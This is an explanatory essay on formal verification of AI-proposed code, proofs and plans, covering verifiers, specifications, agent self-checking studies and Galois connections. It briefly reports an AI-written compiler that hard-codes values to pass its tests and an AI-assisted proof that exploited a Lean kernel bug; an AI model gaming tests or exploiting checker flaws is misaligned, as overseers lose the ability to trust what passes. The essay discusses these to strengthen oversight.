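# Propose-verify adjunctions and the formal verification of AI-generated code and plans

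## What does it mean to verify something an AI proposes?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise written requirement, with a machine checking every step of the proof. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, but few software projects use it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) attributes this to labour, because proving a program correct takes people much longer than writing it. Language models may change that, because a model can write both the program and the proof and leave separate software to check them. The paper calls this vericoding and contrasts it with vibe coding, in which a model turns an ordinary-language description into code and nobody proves anything about the result. The same division of work also suits mathematical proofs and plans that a robot or software agent will carry out.

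Verification is needed partly because small error rates compound in large systems. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, cites Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 remark that if a system has N modules, each correct with probability p, and the errors are independent, then the whole system is correct with probability p^N. If p is 99.9%, that probability is 37% for a thousand modules and less than 1% for five thousand. The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic, since faults in real software tend to cluster, but a code generator that usually gets each module right will still not usually produce a correct large system.

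### The parts and their names

The *proposer* is whatever produces the work, usually a language model but possibly a person or a search program. A *candidate* is a program, proof or plan that the proposer has put forward and nobody has yet accepted. The *verifier* is a mechanical checker that accepts or rejects the candidate against a *specification*, a formal statement of what the candidate must satisfy. The verifier often needs more than the candidate itself, so the proposer also supplies a *certificate*, which is extra evidence, such as a proof, that the verifier can check mechanically. Nothing else from the proposer affects the verdict, including a model's explanation of why its code is right.

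Write V(p, S, c) for the verdict on candidate p, specification S and certificate c. Two properties describe how good the verifier is:

- *Soundness*: if V(p, S, c) is "accept", then p satisfies S.
- *Completeness*: if p satisfies S, then there is some certificate c for which V(p, S, c) is "accept".

Neither soundness nor completeness is worth much alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Designers of real verifiers generally insist on soundness and tolerate some incompleteness. An acceptance therefore means that the candidate meets the specification, but a rejection may mean either that the candidate is wrong or only that the certificate was inadequate. In *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 77 classical algorithms, for example, a model that writes correct code but omits one necessary proof annotation fails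 the task.

An acceptance also depends on the *trusted base*, the parts that must be correct for the acceptance to mean anything. It includes the checker and any tool that translates the program into the form the checker reads. The main attraction of this arrangement for AI is that the proposer is outside the trusted base, so people can rely on what passes without understanding or trusting the model.

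### Four attempts at a sorting function

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that sorts a list of non-negative integers, and the model returns four candidates. Candidate p1 returns its input unchanged. Candidate p2 always returns the empty list. Candidate p3 returns a list of zeros of the same length as the input. Candidate p4 is insertion sort, which inserts the items one at a time into their places in an already sorted list.

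Three properties might go into the specification: the output is ordered (f1), it has the same length as the input (f2), and it is a rearrangement of the input, with the same items each appearing as many times as before (f3). *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of Software Foundations, a textbook for the proof assistant Rocq, defines "ordered" with three rules: the empty list is ordered; a list of one item is ordered; and a list that begins x, y is ordered if x ≤ y and the list from y onwards is ordered. A candidate meets a property only if the property holds for every possible input.

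| Candidate | f1: ordered | f2: same length | f3: rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1: returns the input | no | yes | yes |
| p2: returns the empty list | yes | no | no |
| p3: returns zeros | yes | yes | no |
| p4: insertion sort | yes | yes | yes |

Any rearrangement of a list has the same length as the list, so f3 implies f2, and f2 adds nothing to a specification that already contains f1 and f3. On a quick reading, f1 and f2 together ("ordered, and as long as the input") could pass for a description of sorting, but p3 satisfies both. Zhao and colleagues checked their own specifications for this kind of gap. For representative hard tasks, they proved in Lean, a proof assistant, that dropping any one clause allows unintended behaviour. For example, without the rearrangement clause, an arbitrary sorted list passes.

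Even together, f1 and f3 don't constrain running time, so bubble sort and merge sort are equally acceptable, and a user who needed the faster one would have to specify that separately.

### Testing covers some inputs, proof covers all of them

A test runs the candidate on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. All four candidates are right on the empty list. On [0, 0, 0], p1, p3 and p4 are right, and on [1, 2, 3], only p1 and p4 are. All three bad candidates fail on [3, 1, 2], which shows that testing takes little effort and can find many errors when the input is well chosen.

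Tests become unreliable when the proposer can fit its output to them. A fifth candidate could pass a test suite of any length by storing the correct answer for every list in it and returning any other list unchanged. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reports in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a C compiler AI agents wrote for Anthropic similarly hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. Because a model can easily write code to fit unit tests, Bursuc and colleagues withhold the tests from the models in their benchmark and run them afterwards as an additional check.

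A proof can show that a program is correct for every input without running it. For insertion sort, the proof uses two facts about the step that inserts an item x into a list: if the list was ordered, it stays ordered, and the new list is a rearrangement of the old one with x added. The sort starts with an empty list, which is ordered, and inserts the items one at a time. Each insertion preserves the order and adds exactly that item, so the result is correct for lists of length one, therefore for lists of length two, and so on for every length. This method of proof is called mathematical induction.

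"All inputs" means all inputs that the specification covers. De Moura describes an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data at every compression level. The theorem covers only data smaller than 1024³ bytes, about a gigabyte, though the code may well work on larger files. Later, *Who watches the watchers* used a Claude agent to attack this library with over 105 million automatically generated test runs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that the two bugs the agent found were both outside what the proofs cover. Testing is therefore still useful after a proof is done, because it can find bugs in what the proof leaves out.

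### Verification and validation

Whether a candidate meets its specification is one question, and whether the specification is the right one is another. The usual names are *verification* for the work on the first and *validation* for the work on the second. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, give the verification side a formula. For a program P, a precondition "pre" and a postcondition "post", the claim is that for all states s and t:

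pre(s) and (P, started in s, finishes in t) ⟹ post(s, t)

The formula means that whenever P starts in a state that meets the precondition, and finishes, the start and end states together meet the postcondition. A program that loops forever satisfies the formula for every postcondition because it never reaches an end state, so termination needs a separate proof. The formula also depends on an exact account of what each instruction of the programming language does, which someone has to write too.

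Validation means checking whether "pre" and "post" capture what the user wanted. Zhai and colleagues asked agents to specify a loop that adds up numbers and prove it correct. Some agents' proofs succeeded but covered only inputs of zero or below, and it took a separate check on the range of inputs to catch the problem.

No proposer can get a false theorem past a sound verifier, but a candidate can still satisfy a specification without doing what was intended, as p3 does with f1 and f2. De Moura's claim that "A proof cannot be gamed" therefore goes too far. Princeton's *Insertion Sort*, an earlier edition of the same textbook chapter, makes a more careful claim. It says that a program can be proved to satisfy its specification, but no proof can show that the specification is the right one. It suggests defining "ordered" in two different ways and proving the definitions equivalent, which raises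 confidence in the specification but doesn't prove it right.

### Three parts of a verified program, and two families of tools

A verified program consists of a specification, an implementation and a proof. For insertion sort, in Lean's notation, they look roughly like this (h :: t is a list whose first item is h and whose remainder is t):

```
-- specification
def Correct (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
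  ∀ xs, Ordered (f xs) ∧ Rearrangement xs (f xs)

-- implementation
def place (x : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | []     => [x]
  | h :: t => if x ≤ h then x :: h :: t else h :: place x t

def sort : List Nat → List Nat
  | []     => []
  | h :: t => place h (sort t)

-- proof
theorem sort_correct : Correct sort := ...
```

The dots stand for the induction described above, written out in steps small enough for a machine to check. In vericoding, a person usually supplies the specification, and the model must supply the implementation and the proof. Some systems combine all three in one object. Frade's *Verified Insertion Sort in Rocq* gives the function a type that requires it to return the output list with a certificate that the list is ordered and is a rearrangement of the input.

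Dafny and Verus work in similar ways. Dafny is a programming language designed for verification, and Verus adds verification to Rust, a language for systems software. The programmer, or the model, attaches a *contract* to each function: a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the result. Loops also need an *invariant*, a statement that holds before the loop and after every pass through it. From the code and these annotations, the tool computes logical formulas that, if true, guarantee that the code meets its contract. For a loop, the formulas express that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that the invariant and the loop's exit condition together imply what the code after the loop relies on. The tool passes these formulas to an SMT solver, an automatic solver for logical formulas over numbers, arrays and similar data.

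Finding the invariant is often the hard part. In *Insertion sort (arrays)*, Filliâtre uses a related tool called Why3 and notes that insertion sort on arrays is harder to verify than some faster sorting algorithms. The inner loop shifts items along to make room, so partway through, one value is missing from the array and another appears twice, and f3 is false. His invariant is instead that putting the missing value back would make the array a rearrangement of the original.

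In the proof assistants Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), the user builds a proof with *tactics*, commands that each transform the current goal into simpler ones. The tactics produce a complete proof object, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step of it. *The Supervisionary proof-checking kernel* (2022) traces this design to Robin Milner's proof assistant LCF, in which only the kernel can certify a theorem and all other automation must submit its work to the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that tactics can be arbitrarily complicated or faulty, because the kernel still checks what they produce. A language model can also work outside the kernel and submit proofs to it, without any change to the design.

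SMT solvers require less effort than proof assistants but more trust. An SMT solver fills in most of the small proof steps, but it can answer "unknown" or never finish, since no procedure decides all such formulas. It also enlarges the trusted base. Zhao and colleagues describe Z3, a widely used solver, as a massive system with a known history of bugs. A proof assistant requires much more explicit proof and leaves less to trust. De Moura adds that a solver's bare pass or fail gives an AI "nothing to learn from". That seems overstated, given that the pass rate of Google's Gemini 3 Flash in Dafny nearly tripled over fifteen rounds of repair from error messages in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

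A small kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited an error in the kernel, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. The kernel also checks the program only as a mathematical object, so anyone who runs the compiled version trusts the compiler as well. For proofs from a source that may be hostile, such as "unaligned AI", the Lean reference manual recommends that the user write the theorem statement independently, build the submitted proof in an isolated environment, and replay it through the kernel, an external checker or both.

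### Afterthought and structured operation

Verification is an *afterthought* when the proposer finishes a candidate, the verifier accepts or rejects it, and the verdict has no further use. Bursuc and colleagues come close to this view when they imagine verification as "a built-in final step of future compilers", but in their own experiments they already go further by returning the error messages to the model and letting it try again.

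Verification is a *structured operation* when checks combine by known laws and guide generation while it is still under way. The sorting table gives a small example. Candidates p2, p3 and p4 meet f1, and p1 and p4 meet f3, so only the overlap, p4, meets both, and nobody has to run a new check on the combined specification. Checks can also combine across the parts of a program. The proof about `sort` can rest on the two facts about `place` without depending on how `place` works inside, so a programmer could substitute another version with the same two guarantees and keep the rest of the proof. Bursuc and colleagues explain that Lean supports this by letting one theorem depend on the statement of another but never on its proof.

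Two components can each pass their own tests and still fail when combined. De Moura holds that proofs against a shared specification rule this out. This is a demanding condition because someone has to write that specification and get it right. Saying that proposing and verifying form an adjunction, a precise two-way correspondence from category theory, means claiming another law of this kind, between sets of candidates and sets of properties.

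## Is checking a proposal easier than producing it?

Relying on an untrusted proposer makes most sense when checking a candidate takes less work than producing one. For example, 8051 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can confirm this with one multiplication. Without them, a person might divide 8051 by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and would not find a factor until 83, the 23rd prime. The pair (83, 97) is a certificate, and it works equally well whether it came from a careful search or a lucky guess.

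How much easier checking is than producing depends on how good the search method is. Someone who looks for a difference of two squares can factor 8051 almost at once, since 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Nobody has published a fast method for factoring the product of two large, well-chosen primes on ordinary computers, but checking proposed factors by multiplying them is still easy.

The same gap exists for proofs. A proof checker compares each step of a finished proof with the rules, so the amount of work depends on that proof. A search for a proof has to choose each step, and with ten options at each of twenty steps there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point out that checking whether a given text proves a given sentence always finishes within a number of steps that can be bounded in advance. So does running a program on one input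 for a fixed number of steps.

Without a certificate, checking a proposal can be harder than producing it. Multiplying 83 by 97 easily produces a number with exactly two prime factors, but a person who sees only 8051 has to factor it to check that property. If the factors come with the number, the person only has to multiply the two small numbers and check that each is prime. "Verification" can mean either deciding whether a candidate is correct or checking evidence that it is, and these tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

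### One example or every case

Let R(a, w) be a check that always finishes with yes or no, where a is a problem and w is a possible answer to it. Logicians distinguish two kinds of statement about such a check:

- A *Σ1 statement* has the form ∃w R(a, w): some w passes the check.
- A *Π1 statement* has the form ∀w R(a, w): every w passes the check.

The letters Σ and Π come from an older notation that wrote "some" as a sum and "every" as a product, and the 1 means a single block of such quantifiers. "This sentence has a proof" is Σ1, and one proof confirms it. "No input ever makes this program cause harm" is Π1 if harm is defined so that a finite run can reveal it. One harmful input refutes the statement, but harmless inputs can't establish it, however many are tested.

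A claim about a few cases can be proved by checking them all. We can prove that 8053 is prime by showing that none of the 24 primes up to 89 divides it, because any factor pair would include a number below its square root. In principle, a claim about a real computer can be checked the same way, since a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. Kang and Kim note that nobody could carry out such a check for billions of bits, so in practice a claim about all states needs a proof that doesn't visit them one by one.

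The halting problem is the standard example of the difference. "This program eventually stops" is Σ1 because its witness is a number of steps, which can be checked by running the program for that long. "This program never stops" is Π1 because it means the program is still running after every number of steps. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program stops.

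It follows that no system of certificates can cover every program that runs forever. If one did, we could solve the halting problem by alternating between running a program for another step and checking the next possible certificate that it never stops. Eventually, either the program would stop or a certificate would pass the check.

A better proposer doesn't change this. Kang and Kim consider a loop that tries a limited number of candidates for a problem, outputs "yes" at the first success and outputs "no" if all of them fail. They assume that the proposer and the limit are computable and defined for every problem. Every "yes" is correct, but if no procedure can decide which problems have an answer, the loop outputs a wrong "no" for infinitely many of them. (If it made only finitely many mistakes, storing them as exceptions would give a correct procedure.) Training a model on every proof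 ever written would let it solve more problems within the same limit, but its failure to find an answer would still not show that there is none.

It is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe. The usual method is to find an invariant that rules out harm, like the loop invariants that Dafny and Verus require. The proof that the invariant holds is finite but covers infinitely many runs, so "there is a proof that this program is safe" is a Σ1 statement even though "this program is safe" is Π1. In any fixed consistent theory with enough arithmetic, some true Π1 statements have no proof, so a few safe programs may have no safety proof there.

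That loss is often tolerable, because a user who wants *some* program that does a job can reject any candidate without a proof and ask for one that is easier to verify. Someone who has to judge someone else's existing program may not have that choice.

### How much real work is easy to check?

Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, who both work on AI alignment, disagree about how far the easy cases extend. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth's "best guess" is that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally easy. According to Wentworth, Christiano has sometimes summarised this as "verification is easier than generation", but Wentworth suspects the underlying intuition is stronger. If that intuition is right, people can delegate a great deal to AI systems, including research on making AI safe, and check the results. Wentworth puts the chance that Christiano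 is basically right at approximately zero. He still thinks there is a significant chance that most alignment work will be delegated successfully, but he doesn't expect that to be the usual outcome.

His main evidence is the ordinary goods in his house. He expects that if he researched almost any of them in depth, he would find flaws that make his life worse and that would have been worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. In the comments Wentworth adds harder cases:

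- He can't write down a formal test for which refrigerator best serves his long-term values. Even a purported proof wouldn't help, because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were right.
- A hundred workers each build one part of a product that fails if any part is wrong. It fails, and none of them can tell whether their own part was good.
- A contractor delivers a large piece of C code. Formal tools could in principle check it, but stating the requirements formally would take at least as much work as writing the code, and a security expert would still distrust the tool's assumptions.

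Several replies under the post narrow the disagreement. One commenter says that a buyer with little time needs a purchase that improves on the alternatives, not a better one that would take enormous effort to identify, and that learning more about popular products mostly reveals good features. Another distinguishes formal computational problems, for which "easy to verify" has an exact meaning, from "choose a refrigerator", which nobody can state as a computation. A third argues that the danger comes from code that a reviewer wrongly believes they have understood, since they can send back code that is too confusing to follow. One reply also suggests that people ask AI for work that comes with a proof, because mathematical proofs are much easier to validate than air conditioners.

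The refrigerator example is a case of validation, because there is no specification to verify against. The hundred workers lack contracts for the separate parts, and with good enough contracts each worker could check one part alone. Wentworth's examples therefore only slightly weaken the claim that checking a proof against a fixed specification takes little work, but they cast much more doubt on the hope that most valuable work comes with such a specification. His point about the work of writing one applies directly to verified software.

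### Agents that check their own work

An agent without a formal verifier has to devise its own checks, such as running its program on an example or inspecting the files it has made. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works for agents that operate a computer through text commands. They ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench2.1. For each run, language-model judges identified when the agent first had a complete candidate. The researchers then rebuilt the computer's state at that moment and ran the benchmark's official test to find out whether the candidate was correct when the agent began to check it.

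The agents checked their candidates 99.5% of the time. When a check showed an error, the candidate was wrong 92.7% of the time. But the checks exposed only 61.4% of the wrong candidates, and only 51.5% of the candidates that passed were correct. Since 31.9% of all first candidates were correct, passing was some evidence of correctness. The agents repaired about half of the errors their checks exposed.

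Stronger models did not catch a larger share of their own errors. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 49.6% of its wrong candidates, against 69.8% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, plausibly because a strong model makes fewer obvious mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to find. GPT-5.5 was far better at repair, fixing 75.5% of exposed errors against 23.7%. Its passes were also more reliable (64.2% against 29.8%), partly because more of its candidates were right.

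The judges counted a narrow check as a pass if it succeeded, even if it only confirmed that a file existed, so a "pass" could be very weak evidence. They also counted an error as exposed if it was visible in the output, whether or not the agent noticed it at first, so the detection rate may overstate how well the agents detected errors. All ten models used the same control software. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the judges' accuracy ranged from 77% to 87%.

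Even so, self-checking was useful. Average accuracy rose from 31.9% at the first complete candidate to 57.3% at the end of the run. Luo and colleagues also trained three Qwen models on a stronger model's checks and repairs of candidates that the Qwen models had produced. This training raised the Qwen models' success rates by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points.

In one of the example runs, the model had to complete a proof in Rocq that n + m = m + n. Its first attempt used a rewriting step in the wrong direction, and Rocq rejected it. The model replaced the step, and the proof compiled. Because Rocq is a sound verifier, this last check was conclusive for the theorem as stated, unlike a trial run of an ordinary program.

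### Suspecting an error and confirming one

Telling whether a large program has a security hole is hard, but confirming a correct report of one is often much easier. This suggests dividing checking into a search for possible errors and a judgement on each. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built OSVerify on this idea. It reviews mathematical solutions written in ordinary language, and human experts then examine the ones that pass.

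OSVerify's error proposer splits a solution into smaller and smaller pieces and looks for possible errors in each piece, with the whole solution as context. Its validator then classifies each suspected error as unreal, minor or substantial. It repeats this 16 times per error, and the share of "substantial" verdicts becomes that error's score. OSVerify rejects the solution if the highest score reaches a chosen threshold. A rejection comes with an error that a person can inspect, while a pass means only that no suspected error reached the threshold. This resembles the difference between Σ1 and Π1, but here a language model both proposes and validates the errors, and neither a rejection nor a pass comes with a proof.

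To test whether confirming is easier, Nie and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b either a whole solution or a solution with one named error. They measured how often its scores put a randomly chosen good item and bad item in the right order, where chance gives 0.5. The result was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for named errors. This comparison leaves out the work of finding the errors, so the results of the complete system matter more. The table gives the percentage of invalid solutions each method rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones, on two sets of competition problems and one of research problems (FirstProof-Eval).

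| Method (gpt-oss-120b) | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole solution | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

Suppose that one research solution in a hundred is valid, and that filtering wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones. Based on the FirstProof-Eval figures, experts would then read about 68 solutions for each valid one they found if the solutions were filtered by voting, and about 45 if they were filtered by OSVerify.

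Those savings may not carry over fully to new problems, because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used to report the results. The samples are also small. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives 35 valid and 59 invalid solutions for FirstProof-Eval, so the 5% limit allowed only one wrongful rejection. With a limit of zero, OSVerify without the trained validator rejected nothing on Putnam100. The models were deliberately weak, to imitate problems that a model can't reliably solve.

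Liu, a co-author of the OSVerify paper, reports that OSVerify, when run with stronger models, found a mistake in each of eleven mathematical preprints from OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision. OSVerify also found an error that twelve rounds of review by other AI systems had missed in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. These selected successes don't show how many errors OSVerify missed.

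Strict checking can also reject good work. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a language-model agent examined 21 proofs step by step. It caught all ten invalid proofs but rejected three of the eleven valid ones. According to the paper, language models often mistake a field's unstated conventions for errors. Catching all ten invalid proofs is encouraging, but a checker that misses one invalid proof in ten on average would still do so about a third of the time.

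### Better search and wider acceptance

When an agent starts solving more tasks, it may have become better at finding acceptable solutions, or the verifier may now accept solutions to tasks that were previously impossible. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves theorems that separate these explanations. Each system Lu considers has a verifier and rules about which records, such as a log of tests or edits, may accompany a solution. Some records are available by default and others only with optional support. The verifier is sound, its final check is fast, and all the objects have limited length. L is the set of tasks that have an acceptable solution by default, and F is the set of tasks that have one with any permitted support.

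The containment result compares an old system S with a new system T. Suppose that whenever T accepts some solution to a task with a given record, S would also accept some solution to that task with the same record. Suppose also that S permits, with some support, every record that T permits by default. Then every task in T's L is in S's F, so a better proposer alone can't take a system beyond its old F. The proof applies the two assumptions in turn, and Lu calls the result elementary. A related result shows that moving a fast, deterministic check from the rules into the verifier, or back, changes neither L nor F.

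Sound pruning skips candidates that are inconsistent with the counterexamples found so far. If the list of candidates is fixed and finite, and an exact verifier returns a true counterexample for every wrong candidate, a search with pruning finds the same first correct candidate as a search that tries them all, with no more verifier calls. Lu tested this on small logic programs with eight inputs and seven gates, where each gate could be AND, OR or XOR. Trying every candidate took 1,094 verifier calls on average, and using counterexamples took 10.42. These counts exclude the work of filtering candidates, and the test didn't involve a language model. Both searches could solve the same 2,187 tasks. When only the four gates next to the inputs could be changed, only 81 tasks were solvable by any search.

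Amplification reduces a randomized verifier's error by running it repeatedly and taking the majority verdict. Suppose that, for every complete submission, the verifier accepts with probability either at most 1/3 or at least 2/3. Taking the majority of N independent runs on the same submission, with N odd, leaves L and F unchanged and reduces the error to at most e^(−N/18), which is below 1% for 83 runs. "Error" here means a verdict that differs from the verifier's more likely one, so voting doesn't help when the more likely verdict is wrong. Repeated votes by one language model may also miss the same errors. Nie and colleagues found that the benefit of extra votes on whole solutions levelled off.

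*Depth.* Some requirements have the form "there is a proposal that survives every challenge". Asking a few critics for objections doesn't check every challenge. Other requirements alternate between "some" and "every" more often. When the proposals and challenges are short strings and the final check is fast, all these requirements belong to the polynomial hierarchy. Lu shows that if levels k and k + 1 of this hierarchy differ, there is a task on which every sound exact verifier with k alternating blocks of "some" and "every" misses at least one input that a particular exact verifier with k + 1 blocks accepts. Most theorists expect the levels to differ, but nobody has proved it.

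Suppose that a fast test picks out a family of proposals, and that a fast exact checker accepts short certificates for them. Suppose also that a proposal in the family survives every challenge exactly when it has a certificate the checker accepts. Then searching for a proposal that survives every challenge is equivalent to searching for a proposal together with its certificate. The second assumption is strong, because it requires the checker to be both sound and complete for the whole family.

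## How can proposing and verifying form an adjunction?

Anyone who can multiply can check a division. To find 17 ÷ 5 in whole numbers, ignoring the remainder, we look for the largest a such that a × 5 is at most 17, which is 3. In general, for whole numbers a, x and y, with y above zero and ÷ rounding down,

a × y ≤ x exactly when a ≤ x ÷ y.

A question about division can therefore be answered by solving an easier one about multiplication. *Why Adjunctions Matter* (Oliveira, 2023) uses this example to introduce adjunctions to programmers. An adjunction between proposing and verifying would allow similar exchanges. For instance, it could replace a question about everything a verifier might accept with a question about one submission at a time.

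The phrase "propose-verify adjunction" seems to have no founding source, so the four constructions in this section apply standard mathematics to the idea. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match in name. It describes a training method in which a "proposer" invents practice problems for a model learning to write verified code.

### Categories, functors and adjunctions

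A *category* consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from x to y and an arrow from y to z combine into an arrow from x to z. When three arrows follow one another, the result is the same whether we combine the first two or the last two first. Every object also has an identity arrow to itself, which changes nothing when combined with another arrow. In the category of sets, for example, the objects are sets, the arrows are functions, and combining two arrows means applying one function after the other.

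A *functor* F maps one category to another. It sends each object x to an object F(x), and each arrow from x to y to an arrow from F(x) to F(y). It also preserves identity arrows and combinations of arrows.

A functor F from a category C to a category D and a functor G from D back to C form an *adjunction* if, for every x in C and every y in D, the arrows from F(x) to y correspond one to one with the arrows from x to G(y), and the correspondence is natural. F is then the *left adjoint* and G the *right adjoint*. According to nLab's *adjoint functor*, an entry in an online reference work on category theory, "natural" means that the correspondence is preserved under composition with further arrows at either end. If f, from F(x) to y, corresponds to f′, from x to G(y), then for any arrow h from y to some y₂, "f followed by h" must correspond to "f′ followed by G(h)". A matching rule applies to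 arrows into x.

The adjunction that Oliveira calls perhaps the most famous applies directly to verifiers. A verifier can take a specification and a candidate together and return "accept" or "reject". We can turn it into a function that takes only a specification and returns a checker for that specification, which then takes candidates. We can also turn any such function back into a verifier, without losing information in either direction. With two specifications and three candidates, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible verifiers. There are 2³ = 8 possible checkers, so there are also 8² = 64 ways to assign a checker to each specification. Naturality means, for example, that we can relabel the verdicts as 1 and 0 before or after this conversion and get the same result.

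Two arrows connect an object to the result of applying both functors to it. The identity arrow from F(x) to itself corresponds to an arrow from x to G(F(x)), called the *unit*. The identity arrow from G(y) to itself corresponds to an arrow from F(G(y)) to y, called the *counit*. In the verifier example, the counit applies a checker to a candidate.

### Adjunctions between ordered sets

Most of the constructions for proposers and verifiers need only ordered sets, which are a simple kind of category. Any ordered set becomes a category if we draw one arrow from x to y whenever x ≤ y. Identity arrows correspond to x ≤ x, and combining arrows corresponds to the rule that x ≤ y and y ≤ z imply x ≤ z. *Understanding Constructive Galois Connections* (New, 2016) describes ordered sets as basically categories with at most one arrow between objects. A functor between ordered sets is a map that preserves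 the order.

With at most one arrow available, a one-to-one correspondence only requires that one arrow exists exactly when the other does. Naturality comes for free because two arrows with the same start and end are always equal. The definition of an adjunction shrinks to

F(x) ≤ y exactly when x ≤ G(y),

which is a *Galois connection*. Multiplication and division by 5 form one. The unit and counit become two inequalities:

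- unit: x ≤ G(F(x))
- counit: F(G(y)) ≤ y

Multiplying 3 by 5 and then dividing by 5 returns 3, but dividing 17 by 5 and then multiplying by 5 gives only 15, because integer division discards the remainder.

For order-preserving maps, these two inequalities imply the whole connection. If x ≤ G(y), then F(x) ≤ F(G(y)) ≤ y. If F(x) ≤ y, then x ≤ G(F(x)) ≤ G(y). In a Galois connection, G(y) is the largest x for which F(x) ≤ y, so F has at most one right adjoint. Likewise, G has at most one left adjoint.

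A law about combinations follows as well. Suppose the ordered objects are sets, with ⊆ ("is contained in") as the order. Then for any sets A, B₁ and B₂, each of these statements is equivalent to the next:

1. A ⊆ G(B₁ ∩ B₂)
2. F(A) ⊆ B₁ ∩ B₂
3. F(A) ⊆ B₁ and F(A) ⊆ B₂
4. A ⊆ G(B₁) and A ⊆ G(B₂)
5. A ⊆ G(B₁) ∩ G(B₂)

Since this holds for every A, the sets G(B₁ ∩ B₂) and G(B₁) ∩ G(B₂) have the same subsets, so they are equal. A right adjoint therefore preserves intersections. By the same argument, a left adjoint preserves unions. Proving that a checking operation is a right or left adjoint thus also proves the corresponding law.

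### Candidates and the properties they share

The first construction relates sets of candidates to sets of properties. For a set B of properties, let Mod(B) be the set of candidates that meet every property in B. For a set A of candidates, let Th(A) be the set of properties that every candidate in A meets. Then

A ⊆ Mod(B) exactly when B ⊆ Th(A).

The proof is short, because both sides mean that every candidate in A meets every property in B. The names Mod and Th come from logic, where they stand for "models" and "theory". *Foundations of Algebraic Theories and Higher Dimensional Categories* (2019) states the law for mathematical structures and the sentences true of them. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) proves it for objects and their attributes.

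Both maps reverse the order, since adding properties can only remove candidates. To fit the definition of a Galois connection, we order the sets of properties backwards, so that a set with more properties counts as lower. Th is then the left adjoint and Mod the right adjoint.

The four sorting candidates give a complete small example. Candidate p1 returns its input, p2 returns the empty list, p3 returns zeros, and p4 is insertion sort. The properties are "ordered" (f1), "same length as the input" (f2) and "a rearrangement of the input" (f3). Three properties allow eight specifications.

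| Specification B | Mod(B): candidates that pass | Th(Mod(B)): properties those candidates share |
|---|---|---|
| none | p1, p2, p3, p4 | none |
| f1 | p2, p3, p4 | f1 |
| f2 | p1, p3, p4 | f2 |
| f3 | p1, p4 | f2, f3 |
| f1, f2 | p3, p4 | f1, f2 |
| f1, f3 | p4 | f1, f2, f3 |
| f2, f3 | p1, p4 | f2, f3 |
| f1, f2, f3 | p4 | f1, f2, f3 |

For the specification {f1, f2}, Mod{f1, f2} = {p3, p4} and Th{p3, p4} = {f1, f2}, so each set determines the other. Both sides of the law fail when A = {p2, p4} and B = {f1, f2}. The set A isn't contained in Mod(B), because the empty list has the wrong length, and B isn't contained in Th(A), because p2 and p4 share only the property f1.

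The last column always contains the specification itself and sometimes adds to it. Starting from f3 alone, we also get f2. In fact, f3 implies f2 for all programs, but the table can only show this for these four candidates. If nobody had proposed p3, the only candidate left for {f1, f2} would be p4, and f3 would seem to follow from f1 and f2. A bad candidate can therefore be useful, because it can show that two specifications differ when every other candidate satisfies both or neither.

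The law about combinations becomes Mod(B₁ ∪ B₂) = Mod(B₁) ∩ Mod(B₂). The union appears on the left because we ordered the properties backwards. This law let us find p4 by intersecting the lists for f1 and f3.

Formal Philosophy's *Galois loops and obligation carving* (2026), an unsigned online tutorial, applies this construction to a search with counterexamples. Its "obligations" are the cases a correct candidate must handle. The ordinary search picks a surviving candidate, finds an obligation it fails, and discards every candidate that fails the same obligation. The tutorial's version also crosses an obligation off the list once every surviving candidate meets it. This can't change which candidates survive, because

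Mod(Th(Mod(B))) = Mod(B).

This is true because only candidates in Mod(B) can pass Th(Mod(B)), which contains B. All of them do pass, because Th(Mod(B)) contains only properties they share.

The tutorial tested both versions on all 4,096 possible tables with three candidates and four obligations. Both took 1.630 rounds on average, but crossing obligations off reduced the average number of checks from 6.519 to 4.602. That count seems to leave out the work of finding the shared obligations, which the test program could read from a finished table. For real programs, each entry in the table might require its own proof.

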